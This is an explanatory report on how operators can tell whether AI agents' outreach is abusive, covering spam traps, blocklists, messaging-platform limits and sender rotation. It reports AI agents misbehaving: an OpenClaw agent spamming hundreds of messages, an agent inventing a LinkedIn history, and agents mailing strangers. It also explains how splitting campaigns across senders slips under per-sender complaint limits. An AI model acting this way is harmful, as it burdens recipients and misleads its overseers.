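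Some blocklist listings deserve less weight than others. Li and colleagues warn that blocklists can include servers that have never sent spam. Some maintainers also have a financial interest. Gallagher's IBM article, *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, reports that the UCEPROTECT Network charges 89 to 449 Swiss francs per IP address for faster removal. Only about 1% of the domains in Li and colleagues' data used its lists, so a listing there has much less effect than one at Spamhaus. New senders can also go unlisted for a time because no maintainer has seen them yet.

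### Spam traps

Many blocklists rely on spam traps, which are email addresses used to catch senders who write without permission. Spamhaus' *Spamtraps* distinguishes several types, and each points to a different fault in the sender's list.

| Type of trap | What the address is | What mail to it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pristine | An address that never belonged to a user and never appeared on a website | A bought, guessed or invented address |
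| Seeded | An address hidden where people would not normally see it, such as in a page's source code | Automatic collection from websites, or a list from someone who does this |
| Typo | An address at a misspelt domain such as yaaho.com | A typing error, often by a real customer |
| Dead | A real address that its provider closed, rejected mail to for often a year or more, and then reopened as a trap | An old list whose owner did not remove bounces |
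| Live | A real person's address, whose unsolicited mail that person uses to make blocking decisions | Mail that the person did not ask for |

Word to the Wise's *What Spamtraps Tell Us* (2025) similarly treats pristine traps as a sign of a purchased list. Such an address has never had a user who could have signed up, bought something or met the sender at a conference. The main innocent explanation is that someone typed a false address into a sign-up form, but a confirmation message would normally catch this. An agent that writes to strangers has no sign-up form, so this explanation rarely applies, and the agent or whoever supplied the list must have got the address some other way.

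Pristine traps can also reveal invented addresses that the bounce rate misses, because some are at catch-all domains, which accept mail to any address. A message to an invented address at such a domain lowers the agent's bounce rate, but the trap's owner records it. Seeded traps are a particular risk for agents that read the source code of web pages, since they may find addresses that an ordinary visitor would never see.

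Other spam traps can catch well-meaning senders. A charity that emails its donors for the first time in three years may reach dead addresses that have since become traps. Spamhaus also counts addresses such as postmaster@ and abuse@ among the live traps and advises marketers almost never to use them. Even the security warnings in *Lazy Gatekeepers* could therefore have hit traps.

The operator usually can't find out which address was the trap. Trap owners keep this secret because senders would otherwise remove only that address. Spamhaus will often tell Word to the Wise what type of trap was involved, which is enough to decide whether to look for a purchased list, old data or a faulty form. If an agent sent the mail, the next step would be to check where it found each address.

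### The emails to Bruce Schneier

Two emails that the security expert Bruce Schneier published on 2 September 2026 show how little a block can reveal about the sender's intentions. Both senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One, who signed as Tenner, wrote about the obstacles that websites had put in its way. The other, called agentatwork, wrote about hidden instructions to AI systems in sign-up forms. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* suspected that people were posing as agents. Schneier thought this possible, but said that both emails read like AI writing.

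Tenner reported that receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. A server refused the other one with code 450 4.7.25 because the sending machine had no reverse DNS record. Tenner doesn't mention whether it tried again. The code indicates a temporary failure, but another attempt would fail until someone added the record. Counting this refusal as a block gives a block rate of 14%, though seven messages are too few for that figure to mean much.

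Tenner added that Google and Proton Mail had accepted its mail but a stricter, smaller operator had not. Google's rules also require reverse DNS, so if Tenner is right, Google did not enforce that requirement. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) notes that many servers have long rejected mail from machines without a valid reverse DNS record, so the smaller operator's refusal was not unusual.

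According to a delivery note on agentatwork's email, most mail providers refused messages from its own server, so another provider had relayed this one. The note included no figures, but agentatwork's block rate must have been high from its own server and was presumably much lower through the relay, although the sender was the same.

Both senders identified themselves as AI, and neither email to Schneier asked for money. The refusals the senders described reflected server configuration and, probably, the reputation of an IP address. A fraudster with a well-configured server would have avoided those refusals. These accounts also come from the senders themselves, not from external signals. The receiving servers' logs would be better evidence, but only the servers' operators have them.

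### Legitimate newsletters in the junk folder

Filters also mistakenly send legitimate email to junk, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Gallagher describes the case of Study Hall, a newsletter about journalism opportunities with some 50,000 subscribers. A few months after the payment company OutVoice bought it, its open rate fell from around 80% to 10%. Its emails were landing in spam, some with phishing alerts.

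OutVoice, which had four employees, did not know why its newsletter had stopped reaching inboxes. Its co-founder, Issa Diao, wondered whether promoting a partner's contest or trying out affiliate links had caused the problem. The company appealed to Google through a web form but got no clear answer. It also used the newsletter to ask subscribers to mark its emails as safe, but few saw the request because the newsletter wasn't reaching their inboxes. After three or four months the newsletter began reaching inboxes again, and OutVoice never learned why.

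Bouncer, a company that manages mailing lists for other businesses, had more success finding a cause. Its marketing emails had gone to spam for months before its chief executive, Radek Kaczyński, sent a test message and found it in the spam folder. The company had sent little over the summer of 2024, then written to everyone in the autumn from IP addresses that mailbox providers didn't recognise. A few subscribers had forgotten Bouncer and reported its mail as spam. Bouncer cut its list by almost half, separated marketing from other mail and spread its messages over several days, but recovery took nearly a year.

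An agent that suddenly starts a campaign from a quiet domain would produce much the same pattern as Bouncer. Junk placement can also perpetuate itself, because people can't open mail they don't see and filters treat unopened mail as unwanted. By contrast, Gallagher reports that casinos and betting sites often reach the inbox reliably because their subscribers open so much of their mail. Junk placement therefore partly measures whether recipients open the mail, and only indirectly whether the mail is honest.

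Smith can test for junk placement as Kaczyński did, by adding a few of Smith's own Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com addresses to the agent's list and checking where the messages land. The agent should not know which addresses these are. A few test mailboxes can't show how each recipient's filter will behave, but if every test copy goes to junk, a delivery log full of `250 OK` replies is no reason to think the other messages reached inboxes.

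## Rate limits and quality ratings on messaging platforms

An email passes between companies that each see part of the exchange. A closed platform such as LinkedIn handles the whole exchange, so it knows who wrote to whom, who answered, and who blocked or reported the sender. If three people report messages from one user's AI agent, LinkedIn receives all three reports and can restrict that user's account directly.

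WhatsApp can read less of its users' messages than LinkedIn can because encryption hides the text of ordinary chats from the company. It receives recent messages only when someone reports the sender, but it can still count blocks and unanswered messages.

### Three kinds of limit

The term "rate limit" covers rules that measure quite different things:

- A request cap limits how fast or how much an account may send, whoever the messages are for.
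- A contact cap limits how many people an account may write to who have not written first.
- A reaction limit tightens or loosens depending on what recipients do, such as blocking, reporting or ignoring the sender.

An agent that hits a request cap was sending a lot, perhaps because of a programming error. One that hits a contact cap was approaching many strangers, some of whom may have been glad to hear from it. Only a reaction limit reflects what the recipients thought. *Number quality and messaging limit*, a help page from Bird, which connects businesses to WhatsApp, lists the three measures separately as the send rate, the messaging limit and the quality rating.

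### WhatsApp for businesses

Companies use the WhatsApp Business Platform to send messages from their own software. Hale (2026) reported in September that Meta had opened the platform's setup to AI agents, in *You can now let AI handle the setup of your Meta WhatsApp*. The platform normally limits each business number to 80 messages a second, and software that exceeds the limit gets an error code.

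Meta's *Messaging Limits* defines the contact cap, called the messaging limit, as the maximum number of different people a business can message in any 24 hours outside a customer service window. That window opens when a customer writes to the business and lasts 24 hours, so replies within that time don't count. A new business can message 250 people, and the higher levels are 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited.

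To raise its limit from 250 to 2,000, a business must either verify its identity or deliver 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days, using templates with a high quality rating. Templates are message formats that Meta approves in advance, and they are all a business can send outside the service window. Meta reviews the quality of the messages before it grants the increase. After that, the limit rises automatically, one level at a time, if the business sends high-quality messages and has used at least half of its current limit in the past seven days.

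A high limit is therefore mild evidence that earlier recipients did not object much. But the agent may not have earned the limit itself. Since October 2025, all the numbers in a business's portfolio have shared one limit, and each existing portfolio started with the highest limit that any of its numbers had, according to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*. Smith's agent could have a limit of 100,000 because customers liked a colleague's order updates. A low limit is also weak evidence of objections, because a charity that writes to only 100 donors a day will stay at 2,000 however much they like its messages.

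The quality rating is more useful. Braze's *Quality rating and messaging limits* explains that the rating reflects feedback from recipients over the past seven days, including blocks and the reasons people give for them. The rating can be High, Medium, Low or Not rated. Meta doesn't publish how many blocks lead to a Low rating, so an operator can't convert the rating into a complaint rate or compare it with Gmail's 0.3%. A bad campaign stops affecting the rating after seven days, so Smith should save the rating every day while the agent is sending.

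Meta penalises repeated spam in steps, which Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* sets out:

1. The business gets a warning that names the policy it broke.
2. It cannot send templates for one or three days.
3. It cannot send any messages for five, seven or 30 days.
4. Meta locks the account until an appeal succeeds.
5. Meta removes the business permanently.

Meta immediately removes businesses for scams and other severe harms. It may also restrict or remove a business that receives "excessive negative feedback", but does not give a figure for what counts as excessive.

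The notices are more informative than most email refusals. They include examples of allowed and forbidden content, any restrictions in force and instructions for appealing. Meta emails them to every administrator of the account, so Smith should be an administrator and use a mailbox the agent can't open. A business can appeal only some spam penalties, and a review typically takes 24 to 48 hours.

### WhatsApp's cap on unanswered chats

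Personal WhatsApp accounts, and businesses on the ordinary WhatsApp Business app, have a different contact cap. WhatsApp was testing it in October 2025 without giving a number, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). Blu Radio's *WhatsApp pone freno a usuarios intensos* explains that the cap covers new chats with people who have never exchanged messages with the sender or have not answered earlier ones. The app warns users near the limit and shows how many new chats they have left. The count resets on the first of each month. Users who reach the limit can continue their existing chats, as Pulzo's *WhatsApp cambiará la forma de iniciar conversaciones* also reports.

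Martínez Sánchez, in *WhatsApp limitará los nuevos chats*, puts the limit at 150 new chats a month. Neither Blu Radio nor Pulzo gives this figure. Martínez Sánchez also says that WhatsApp temporarily blocks an account when its AI detects possible spam, and lifts the block within 24 hours if the user asks for a review. These blocks seem to be separate from the monthly cap, since reaching the cap does not block an account.

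If the limit is 150, an agent with 500 strangers to contact would have to stop after 150 if nobody replied. Unanswered messages count against the sender here, unlike in a spam-complaint rate. However, a reply doesn't necessarily mean approval. Guido van Rossum's reply to the AI Village agents, "Stop.", would presumably have counted as a response.

The cap also serves Meta's commercial interests because, as Martínez Sánchez notes, it encourages businesses to move to WhatsApp's business products. Some of the people who reach the cap will therefore be small traders rather than spammers. Price is unlikely to deter an agent that moves to the paid platform. In India, a marketing message costs ₹0.8631 before taxes and fees, according to Mint's *WhatsApp Business Platform gets costlier from today* (2026), so 500 pitches would cost about ₹430.

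### Business texting in the United States

Several phone carriers deliver text messages, usually on behalf of a sending service such as Twilio, so text messaging is not a closed platform. But before a business can text from ordinary ten-digit numbers, US carriers require it to register itself and each of its campaigns with The Campaign Registry, a company that keeps these records for them. The registration includes sample messages and an explanation of how recipients agreed to receive them.

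The sending service or carrier refuses texts from an unregistered number, and the sender usually gets an error code. This error is not evidence that anyone objected to the texts. The registration form may reveal more, because an agent that texts strangers can't truthfully explain how they consented. If it described a nonexistent sign-up page on the form, Smith would have clear evidence of deception before the first text went out.

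Registration also determines how much a business can send. AT&T limits texts per minute for each campaign, and T-Mobile limits texts per day for each business. Sending services publish these limits. Both are request caps, which count texts to willing customers as well as to strangers.

Carriers also filter texts for suspected spam and don't publish their full criteria. Twilio uses one error code, 30007, for filtered messages, so the sender may not learn what was wrong with the text. Recipients can report spam by forwarding it to 7726, but the report goes to their carrier, not the sender.

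Opt-outs are easier for an operator to measure. When someone replies STOP, the sending service normally blocks further texts from that sender and records the request. Smith can divide the number of requests by the number of texts delivered and see who opted out. As with email unsubscribes, some of these people may once have wanted the messages, unless the agent texted only strangers.

### LinkedIn

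LinkedIn limits invitations to connect but does not publish the number. ContentIn's *What Is the LinkedIn Weekly Invitation Limit?*, a software company's guide that cites LinkedIn's help pages, puts the usual limit at about 100 a week, and lower for some new accounts. LinkedIn restricts an account that sends invitations too quickly, or whose invitations people often ignore, leave pending or mark as spam. Most restrictions end within about a week, and support staff will not lift them sooner. There is no official figure for direct messages either, but Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks*, an investigation of companies that send sales messages from rented LinkedIn profiles, gives a reported limit of 100 or 150 a week.

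Senders used to get more detail. An old guide in the Journal of Accountancy says recipients could flag an invitation from someone they didn't know. The sender could see who had flagged it, and after repeated flags the platform could suspend the sender's right to invite people and eventually the whole account. A restriction today may result from sending too fast, too many rejections or both. Smith can get some idea of which by checking how many people accepted. If 60 of 90 did, the agent was probably just too fast, but if only five did, most recipients didn't want to connect.

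LinkedIn's user agreement bans bots that add contacts or send messages, according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. An agent that operates a user's account therefore breaks the agreement with its first invitation, even if the recipient welcomes it. When LinkedIn restricts an account for automation, this is evidence that it detected software, but not that the outreach was abusive.

### Telegram and X

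Telegram distinguishes more clearly between sending requests too fast and sending spam. Software that makes requests too fast gets an error stating how many seconds to wait. If users report an account for unwanted messages and Telegram agrees, it stops the account from messaging strangers, though the account can still reply to people who write first. The owner can check the restriction and ask for a review through Telegram's official @SpamBot. Telegram's bot accounts can't message people who haven't contacted them first, so an agent that approaches strangers on Telegram must be using an ordinary user account.

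X's help pages have long given a limit of 500 direct messages a day. Its automation rules allow automated direct messages only to people who have asked for them or clearly shown that they want them. An agent could therefore send 499 unsolicited pitches in a day, each breaking the automation rules, without reaching the limit.

| Limit | Kind | What triggers it | What the sender learns | Published figure |
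|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Business Platform: speed | Request | Too many messages a second | Error code | Yes |
| WhatsApp Business Platform: messaging limit | Contact, with increases that depend on reactions | Too many people outside service windows in 24 hours | Current limit and notice of increases | Yes |
| WhatsApp Business Platform: quality rating | Reaction | Blocks and other negative feedback | High, Medium or Low | No thresholds |
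| WhatsApp app: new chats | Contact, counting people who don't reply | Too many new chats in a month | Warning and remaining number | 150, according to one press report |
| US texting: volume | Request | Too many texts a minute or day | Delay or error code | Yes, through sending services |
| LinkedIn: invitations | Contact and reaction | Speed, ignored invitations or spam reports | A temporary restriction | No |
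| Telegram: speed | Request | Too many requests | Number of seconds to wait | Not for ordinary accounts |
| Telegram: messages to strangers | Reaction | Spam reports that Telegram upholds | Status from @SpamBot | No |

### Two agents on WhatsApp

Suppose two new businesses each run an agent on the WhatsApp Business Platform. The first sells concert tickets. When a concert is cancelled, 9,000 customers write within a few minutes. The agent attempts 120 replies a second, but WhatsApp accepts 80 and refuses 40, which produces 3,000 errors over 75 seconds. The agent then resends the refused replies more slowly, and they all arrive.

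The second agent sells insurance. It writes to 200 strangers a day for a week, or about one every seven minutes. Of these 1,400 people, 140 block it.

| | Ticket agent | Insurance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote first | The customers | The agent |
| Errors from the request cap | 3,000 | 0 |
| Use of the 250-person messaging limit | 0 | 200 a day |
| People who block the sender | 2 of 9,000 (0.02%) | 140 of 1,400 (10%) |

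An operator who watched only the error log would wrongly investigate the ticket agent. Its errors are a technical fault, and its replies don't use up the messaging limit because every customer had written first. The insurance agent stays below both caps, although 140 recipients, one in ten, have blocked it. The operator would probably see its quality rating fall, but Meta does not say at what point blocks lead to a penalty.

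As with bounce rates, the operator should measure each agent separately. If the two agents shared a phone number, their combined block rate would be 1.4% (142 blocks from 10,400 people). Bird shows a separate quality rating for each number, so each agent should have its own number.

### LinkedIn's action against AI tools

LinkedIn has acted against several sales tools and AI-run accounts, but often for reasons other than recipients' objections. In December 2025 it banned Artisan AI, which sells an automated sales agent. LinkedIn objected to the company's use of LinkedIn's name on its website and to data brokers who had used software to copy LinkedIn's data in bulk. It reinstated Artisan after two weeks of negotiations and corrections.

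LinkedIn reportedly removed the company pages of two sales-data firms, Apollo.io and Seamless.AI, in March 2025. *LinkedIn's B2B Data Crackdown* (Rahn, 2026) ties the dispute to LinkedIn's anti-scraping rules and notes that Apollo's page has since returned. In September 2026 a federal judge finalised an agreement that bars the software firms ProAPIs and Netswift from scraping LinkedIn. LinkedIn had accused them of creating millions of fake accounts, according to *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026). LinkedIn said it routinely blocked these accounts within hours, but each could copy hundreds of profiles in that time.

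Other accounts broke the rule that a profile must represent a real person. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents and in August 2025 told one of them, Kyle Law, to create a LinkedIn profile. Kyle filled it partly with invented events and passed the security check by reading a code sent to its email address. LinkedIn eventually banned the account. In a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, Ratliff asks what "inauthentic engagement" can mean on a site that offers to rewrite users' posts with AI. 404 Media reported that LinkedIn had earlier removed at least two profiles of AI "co-workers" that presented themselves as looking for work. LinkedIn explained that users expect authentic interactions, according to Outsource Accelerator's *LinkedIn bans AI job seekers*.

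Ratliff has a point about the site's mixed messages, but a false employment history would mislead readers no matter who wrote it. For an operator, the stated reason for a ban matters more than the ban itself. A ban for scraping is evidence of how an agent collected its data, and a ban for a fictitious profile is evidence of how it presented itself, but neither shows how many people objected to its messages.

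LinkedIn now also ranks suspected AI-generated comments lower instead of removing them, which reduced views of them by more than 20% in tests (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). An agent that comments on potential customers' posts would still find its comments on the page, much as a sender gets a `250 OK` for mail that goes to junk. LinkedIn's EU disclosures for the first half of 2026 show a significant rise in enforcement against inauthentic activity (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity*), which could mean more bots, better detection, or both.

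### The 90-day warning

On 11 February 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, predicted that in less than 90 days spam and automation would overwhelm iMessage, phone calls and Gmail, which would "no longer be usable in any functional sense". Bier added, "And we will have no way to stop it" (The Hans India's *X Product Head Warns Spam Could Make Calls, Messages and Emails “Unusable”*). Bier argued that spammers used to need technical skill and infrastructure, but agent software such as the open-source OpenClaw now let people automate messages cheaply in the hope of earning small sums. Bier expected filters to struggle if thousands of people did this (The News International's *X product head warns AI spam can make iMessage and Gmail unusable*).

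The 90 days ended on 12 May, and people still use all three channels, so the prediction was wrong. In September, Bruce Schneier found two emails from self-described AI agents interesting enough to publish, which suggests that such messages had not made email unusable. Bier was right that agents would send more unsolicited messages. Sloan noticed a sharp rise in personalised email by May, and shortly before the deadline fezubia (2026) argued in *AI-Generated Communication Is Breaking a System Built for Humans* that the prediction's direction was harder to dismiss than its date. Neither Sloan nor fezubia measured how much of the traffic came from agents.

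After the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A contact cap would have missed most of this, because more than 500 of the messages went to only two people, neither of them a stranger. A request cap might have stopped it. Request caps are poor evidence of abusive outreach, but they can catch an agent that is simply out of control.

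## Spreading messages over many senders

Every rate and limit described so far applies to one sender, such as a domain, an IP address, a mailbox or a phone number. Sender rotation means spreading one campaign over several accounts, domains or IP addresses, so that each sends only part of the mail and receives only some of the bounces, complaints and blocks.

Spreading spam over many senders is older than AI agents. A member of the team that analysed missed spam at a large mailbox provider recalled on CircleID (2014) that in 2009, within minutes of the team blocking one domain or IP address, five more seemed to come into use. The trade calls this snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads a traveller's weight over a wide area. Dohrmann, Rodriguez and Schultz, who study spam at Cisco, explain that senders keep the volume from each address low to stay below any limit on reputation or volume.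 Cisco classified 15% of spam in 2014 as snowshoe spam, according to *Melting the Snow* by van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues.

Snowshoe spammers usually pay for their IP addresses. Spamhaus contrasts them with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that internet providers want to get rid of. A snowshoe spammer rents a fairly narrow range of fixed addresses, and some providers are reluctant to lose the customer. The spammer may also blame "a customer of a customer" so that the provider cuts off only a small part of the operation.

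Many honest organisations also send from several addresses. A company with several brands may use a separate domain for each because customers know the brands and not the company. A marketing agency sends mail for dozens of clients, each under the client's own name. Shops often send receipts and advertising from different addresses so that complaints about the advertising don't stop receipts from arriving. Google also encourages senders to give each mailing list its own list identifier or From address.

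In these cases the senders differ in what they send or whom they send it for. With rotation, all the senders share one pitch and one list, and dividing the messages among them mainly affects how the reactions add up.

### What splitting does to the complaint rate

Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 messages and each recipient has a 0.6% chance of complaining, which is twice Gmail's upper limit. The campaign would draw 60 complaints on average. A clean campaign of the same size with a 0.05% complaint rate would average 5, so the two are easy to tell apart.

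Now divide each campaign equally among 50 senders, with 200 messages each. The recipients and messages are the same, so the expected rates and totals don't change. But each abusive sender now expects only 1.2 complaints, and each clean one 0.1. If recipients decide independently, the chance that a sender gets no complaint at all is:

**(1 − complaint rate)^200**

This gives 30% for an abusive sender and 90% for a clean one.

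| | Abusive campaign (0.6%) | Clean campaign (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected complaints in total | 60 | 5 |
| Expected complaints per sender | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Senders with no complaint | 30% | 90% |
| Senders with exactly one | 36% | 9% |
| Senders with two or more | 34% | 0.5% |

One complaint in 200 messages is a rate of 0.5%, so every sender is either at zero or above the 0.3% limit. A provider that judged each sender separately by that limit would miss about 15 of the 50 abusive senders and wrongly flag about five of the 50 clean ones. Waiting for a second complaint would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss two thirds of the abusive senders.

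Pooling complaints across senders makes abusive and clean groups distinguishable again, and even a partial pool helps a lot. Five abusive senders that have sent 1,000 messages between them would draw 6 complaints on average, while five clean ones would draw 0.5. Flagging a group at three complaints, or 0.3%, would miss the abusive group about 6% of the time and wrongly flag the clean group about 1.4% of the time. With all 50 senders pooled and the same 0.3% limit, each error would occur in less than one in 50,000 campaigns.

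Splitting messages among many senders hides rare events much better than common ones. If 8% of the addresses don't exist, a sender with 200 messages still expects 16 bounces, and the chance of having no bounces is below one in ten million. Each sender's bounce rate is therefore still informative, unless someone has already removed the invalid addresses from the list.

The calculation assumes that filters treat all senders alike. But filters may send more of the mail from a domain with no history to junk, which would reduce complaints further.

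### Rules that already pool senders

Gmail counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together when it decides who is a bulk sender, and that status is permanent. In an example from Google, a company sends 2,500 messages a day from solarmora.com and another 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com, which together reach the threshold of about 5,000.

Google's compliance dashboard similarly uses mail from subdomains but shows a single status for the primary domain, based on a rolling average over several days. Moving to a new domain doesn't avoid the rules for large senders either. Google enforces these rules faster on new domains, which it defines as those that haven't sent more than 5,000 messages in a day since the start of 2024.

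Some of the limits described earlier apply to the whole account instead. Microsoft caps the number of outside recipients for an entire organisation, WhatsApp sets one limit shared by all of a business's phone numbers, and Amazon SES evaluates a customer's account as a whole.

None of these rules covers separate domains in separate accounts. If 50 unrelated domains send the 10,000 messages, none comes near 5,000, so Gmail's extra requirements for bulk senders, such as one-click unsubscribe, don't apply. Google warns that Postmaster Tools may omit data on days when a domain sends little mail, to protect users' privacy, so the owner might see no spam rate for any of the 50 domains. Gmail still has the complaints, and it may connect the domains in ways it doesn't publish.

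An operator can create the same problem by accident. If Smith put a new campaign identifier on the agent's mail every day, no identifier would collect enough complaints to appear in Google's feedback-loop dashboard. Google advises senders with a high spam rate and few identifiers visible in the dashboard to use fewer identifiers. The dashboard can also show all the mail a domain has signed, whatever name is in the From line, so a company that adds one common signature to all its brands' mail could see their complaints together.

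### SpamTracker and slow blocklists

Blocklists have long had trouble keeping up with changing senders. In *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala recorded the mail that reached two large spam traps in March 2007 and checked whether the Spamhaus or SpamCop blocklist included the sending address when the mail arrived.

| | Messages | From unlisted addresses on arrival | From addresses still unlisted a month later |
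|---|---|---|---|
| First trap | 384,521 | 35% | 20% |
| Second trap | 172,143 | 10% | 8.5% |

Part of the delay came from caution, because many maintainers waited for several reports or checked a case by hand before listing an address. Meanwhile the spammers, who mostly used botnets, kept changing addresses. On any given day, about 10% of the addresses that sent spam to a group of 115 domains had not sent mail to any of them earlier in the study.

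Ramachandran and colleagues reasoned that a spammer's targets change less than the spammer's addresses. Their system, SpamTracker, grouped senders by the domains they wrote to:

1. Count how many messages each IP address sends to each receiving domain within six hours.
2. Group known spamming addresses that write to similar sets of domains, and calculate each group's average pattern.
3. Compare a new address with every group and keep the highest score.

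If *r* lists the messages that the new address sent to each domain, and *c* is a group's average pattern, then:

**score = (r · c) ÷ |c|**

The numerator multiplies the two numbers for each domain and adds up the results. The denominator is the length of *c*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a group averages two messages to each of four domains, so its length is 4. A new address that has sent one message to each of the same four domains scores 8 ÷ 4 = 2. An address that has sent one message to only one of them scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

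The test used the logs of a company that ran email for the 115 domains. The company's filters had let through 620 emails whose senders later appeared on a blocklist. SpamTracker gave 65 of them, about 10%, a score above 5. It could therefore catch some spam earlier than existing methods, but would have missed most of these emails.

A limit of 10 would have blocked about 5% of the mail that the company accepted and only 10% of the mail that it rejected. The false alarm rate is unknown because some of that 5% was probably spam. The company estimated that 15% of all the mail it accepted was spam. The data were also limited, since only about 15% of senders wrote to more than one of the observed domains, and a sender with a single target has hardly any pattern to compare.

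SpamTracker suited botnets, whose machines often worked through similar lists. It would probably do worse against an agent that divides a list of companies among its senders, because each sender would write to different domains. The score also depends on volume, so a sender that writes once to each domain would have to match a group across more than 25 domains to score above 5, even if the group spread its mail evenly over those domains. Clayton's persistent spammer was easier to find because several unrelated customers seemed to run the same mailing list.

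### Linking domains by registration and DNS

Later research tried to find spam domains before they sent any mail. In 2017, van der Toorn and colleagues used a daily survey of DNS records that covered more than 60% of all registered domains. Snowshoe spammers want their mail to pass SPF, so they have to publish records for all the machines that may send it, and their domains tend to have far more DNS records than ordinary ones.

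The researchers trained a program on 35 features of these records, using domains from existing blocklists as examples of spam. More than 93% of the domains it flagged were spam, and it found some of them up to 100 days before the blocklists did. A Dutch network operator tested the method for three months and then adopted it. In one comparison, however, the program's most precise version identified only 6,688 of 14,530 spam domains, or 46%.

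The method looks for one domain with many sending machines. Fifty domains with one ordinary business mailbox each would have short records, like any small firm's. New registrations also can't reveal a spammer who uses someone else's domain. The security company VIPRE found that 33% of commercial spam in the first quarter of 2026 came from compromised accounts and another 32% from free email services, according to TechRadar's *'Nearly two-thirds of spam came from US-based infrastructure'*. TechRadar also reports that attackers are moving to trusted domains as filters get better at spotting new ones.

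Registrars, the companies that register domain names for customers, can see links between domains that the domain name system (DNS) doesn't show. Their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the DNS, require them to act on a domain with proven abuse, but not to check the same customer's other domains. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), from the ICANN body that makes policy for domains such as .com, proposes requiring registrars with enough evidence against one domain to investigate associated ones. Signs of association could include a shared account or owner, similar names, shared name servers and other marks of a coordinated campaign.

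Under the proposal, registrars should also not assume that one shared detail means common control, because two domains with different owners may share a reseller or a privacy service. The duty would not apply when an outsider has hijacked a legitimate domain.

Under the plan, a registrar would check only its own customers' domains, so someone who used ten registrars would face ten separate checks. ICANN's definition of DNS abuse covers spam only when it delivers something worse, such as phishing or malware, so an agent's truthful but unwanted sales pitches would not trigger a check. The plan is not yet binding. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports that it went out for 40 days of comment, and both GNSO's council and ICANN's board would have to approve the final version.

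### Whether varied wording hides a campaign

Filters can also link senders by what they write. This was easier when spammers sent the same text thousands of times, but a language model can write a different version for each recipient.

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the security company Barracuda to study emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often a detector mistook human writing for AI text. By April 2025, the detector classified 51% of spam as AI-written, compared with 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks an employee for a payment.

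Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) includes two spam emails that seem to be reworded versions of each other. It suggests that attackers test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. Its estimate that AI generated 51% of spam covers only emails that Barracuda had identified as unsolicited or malicious, so the share could differ in spam that its filters missed. The estimate covers whether AI wrote the text, not whether AI chose the recipients or sent the messages, so most of this spam may not have come from agents.

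Rewording defeats the simplest ways of matching text. *DOCKET* (2026), which analyses public comments on proposed US regulations, groups near-identical comments with a technique called MinHash. MinHash tolerates changes in spacing or a single word, but fails when someone paraphrases the whole text. Campaigns then look smaller than they are, and more comments look independent than are. A mailbox provider that matched sales pitches this way would make the same mistake.

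In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested several kinds of matching on Telegram. They took real messages from up to 195 public channels about conflicts in the Middle East and added fictional campaigns, each run by 5 to 20 invented channels. They measured how well each method ranked the campaign channels above the real ones. In the table, 1.00 is a perfect ranking and 0.50 is no better than chance.

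| What the method compares | When the channels share it | When they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | 1.00 | Uninformative |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

Matching by meaning did much better. It found every campaign that posted its message often, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Quieter campaigns with vague claims still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but on average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels in the hardest case, the method also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. Many of these real channels relayed the same sources as each other.

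Honest businesses could have the same problem if they ask the same AI models to write their sales emails. In a second test, language models also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Those posts resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, and the score for matching by meaning fell to around 0.6. The paper warns that real campaigns may become harder to find as more ordinary messages come from AI. The test covered public posts about a war, so the exact figures don't carry over to email, but the difficulty probably does.

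Varied wording therefore makes matching by content much less effective, though not useless. It has less effect on where the messages lead, since fifty differently worded pitches may still lead to the same website. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of them, but 73.0% asked the recipient to visit a link.

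Matching messages by a shared link doesn't always work. Among phishing emails about invoices, the share that asked for a phone call or other offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A shared phone number can then be used instead, but some messages contain neither. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 relied on conversation, often by asking the recipient to reply.

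Scammers also replace phone numbers and web addresses after someone detects them, according to *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026), which collected 175,430 scam conversations that Reddit users had posted. Many of the scams still followed rigid templates, so the order in which a conversation unfolds may be a better way to connect senders than a phone number that appears in only a few messages.

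### What can still link the senders

| Shared feature | Who can see it | Why unrelated senders might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Mailbox providers, for their own users | They sell to the same trade or bought the same list |
| Destination, such as a link, phone number or reply address | Recipients and mailbox providers | Independent dealers promote one manufacturer's product |
| Payment | Sending services and registrars | An agency pays for many clients |
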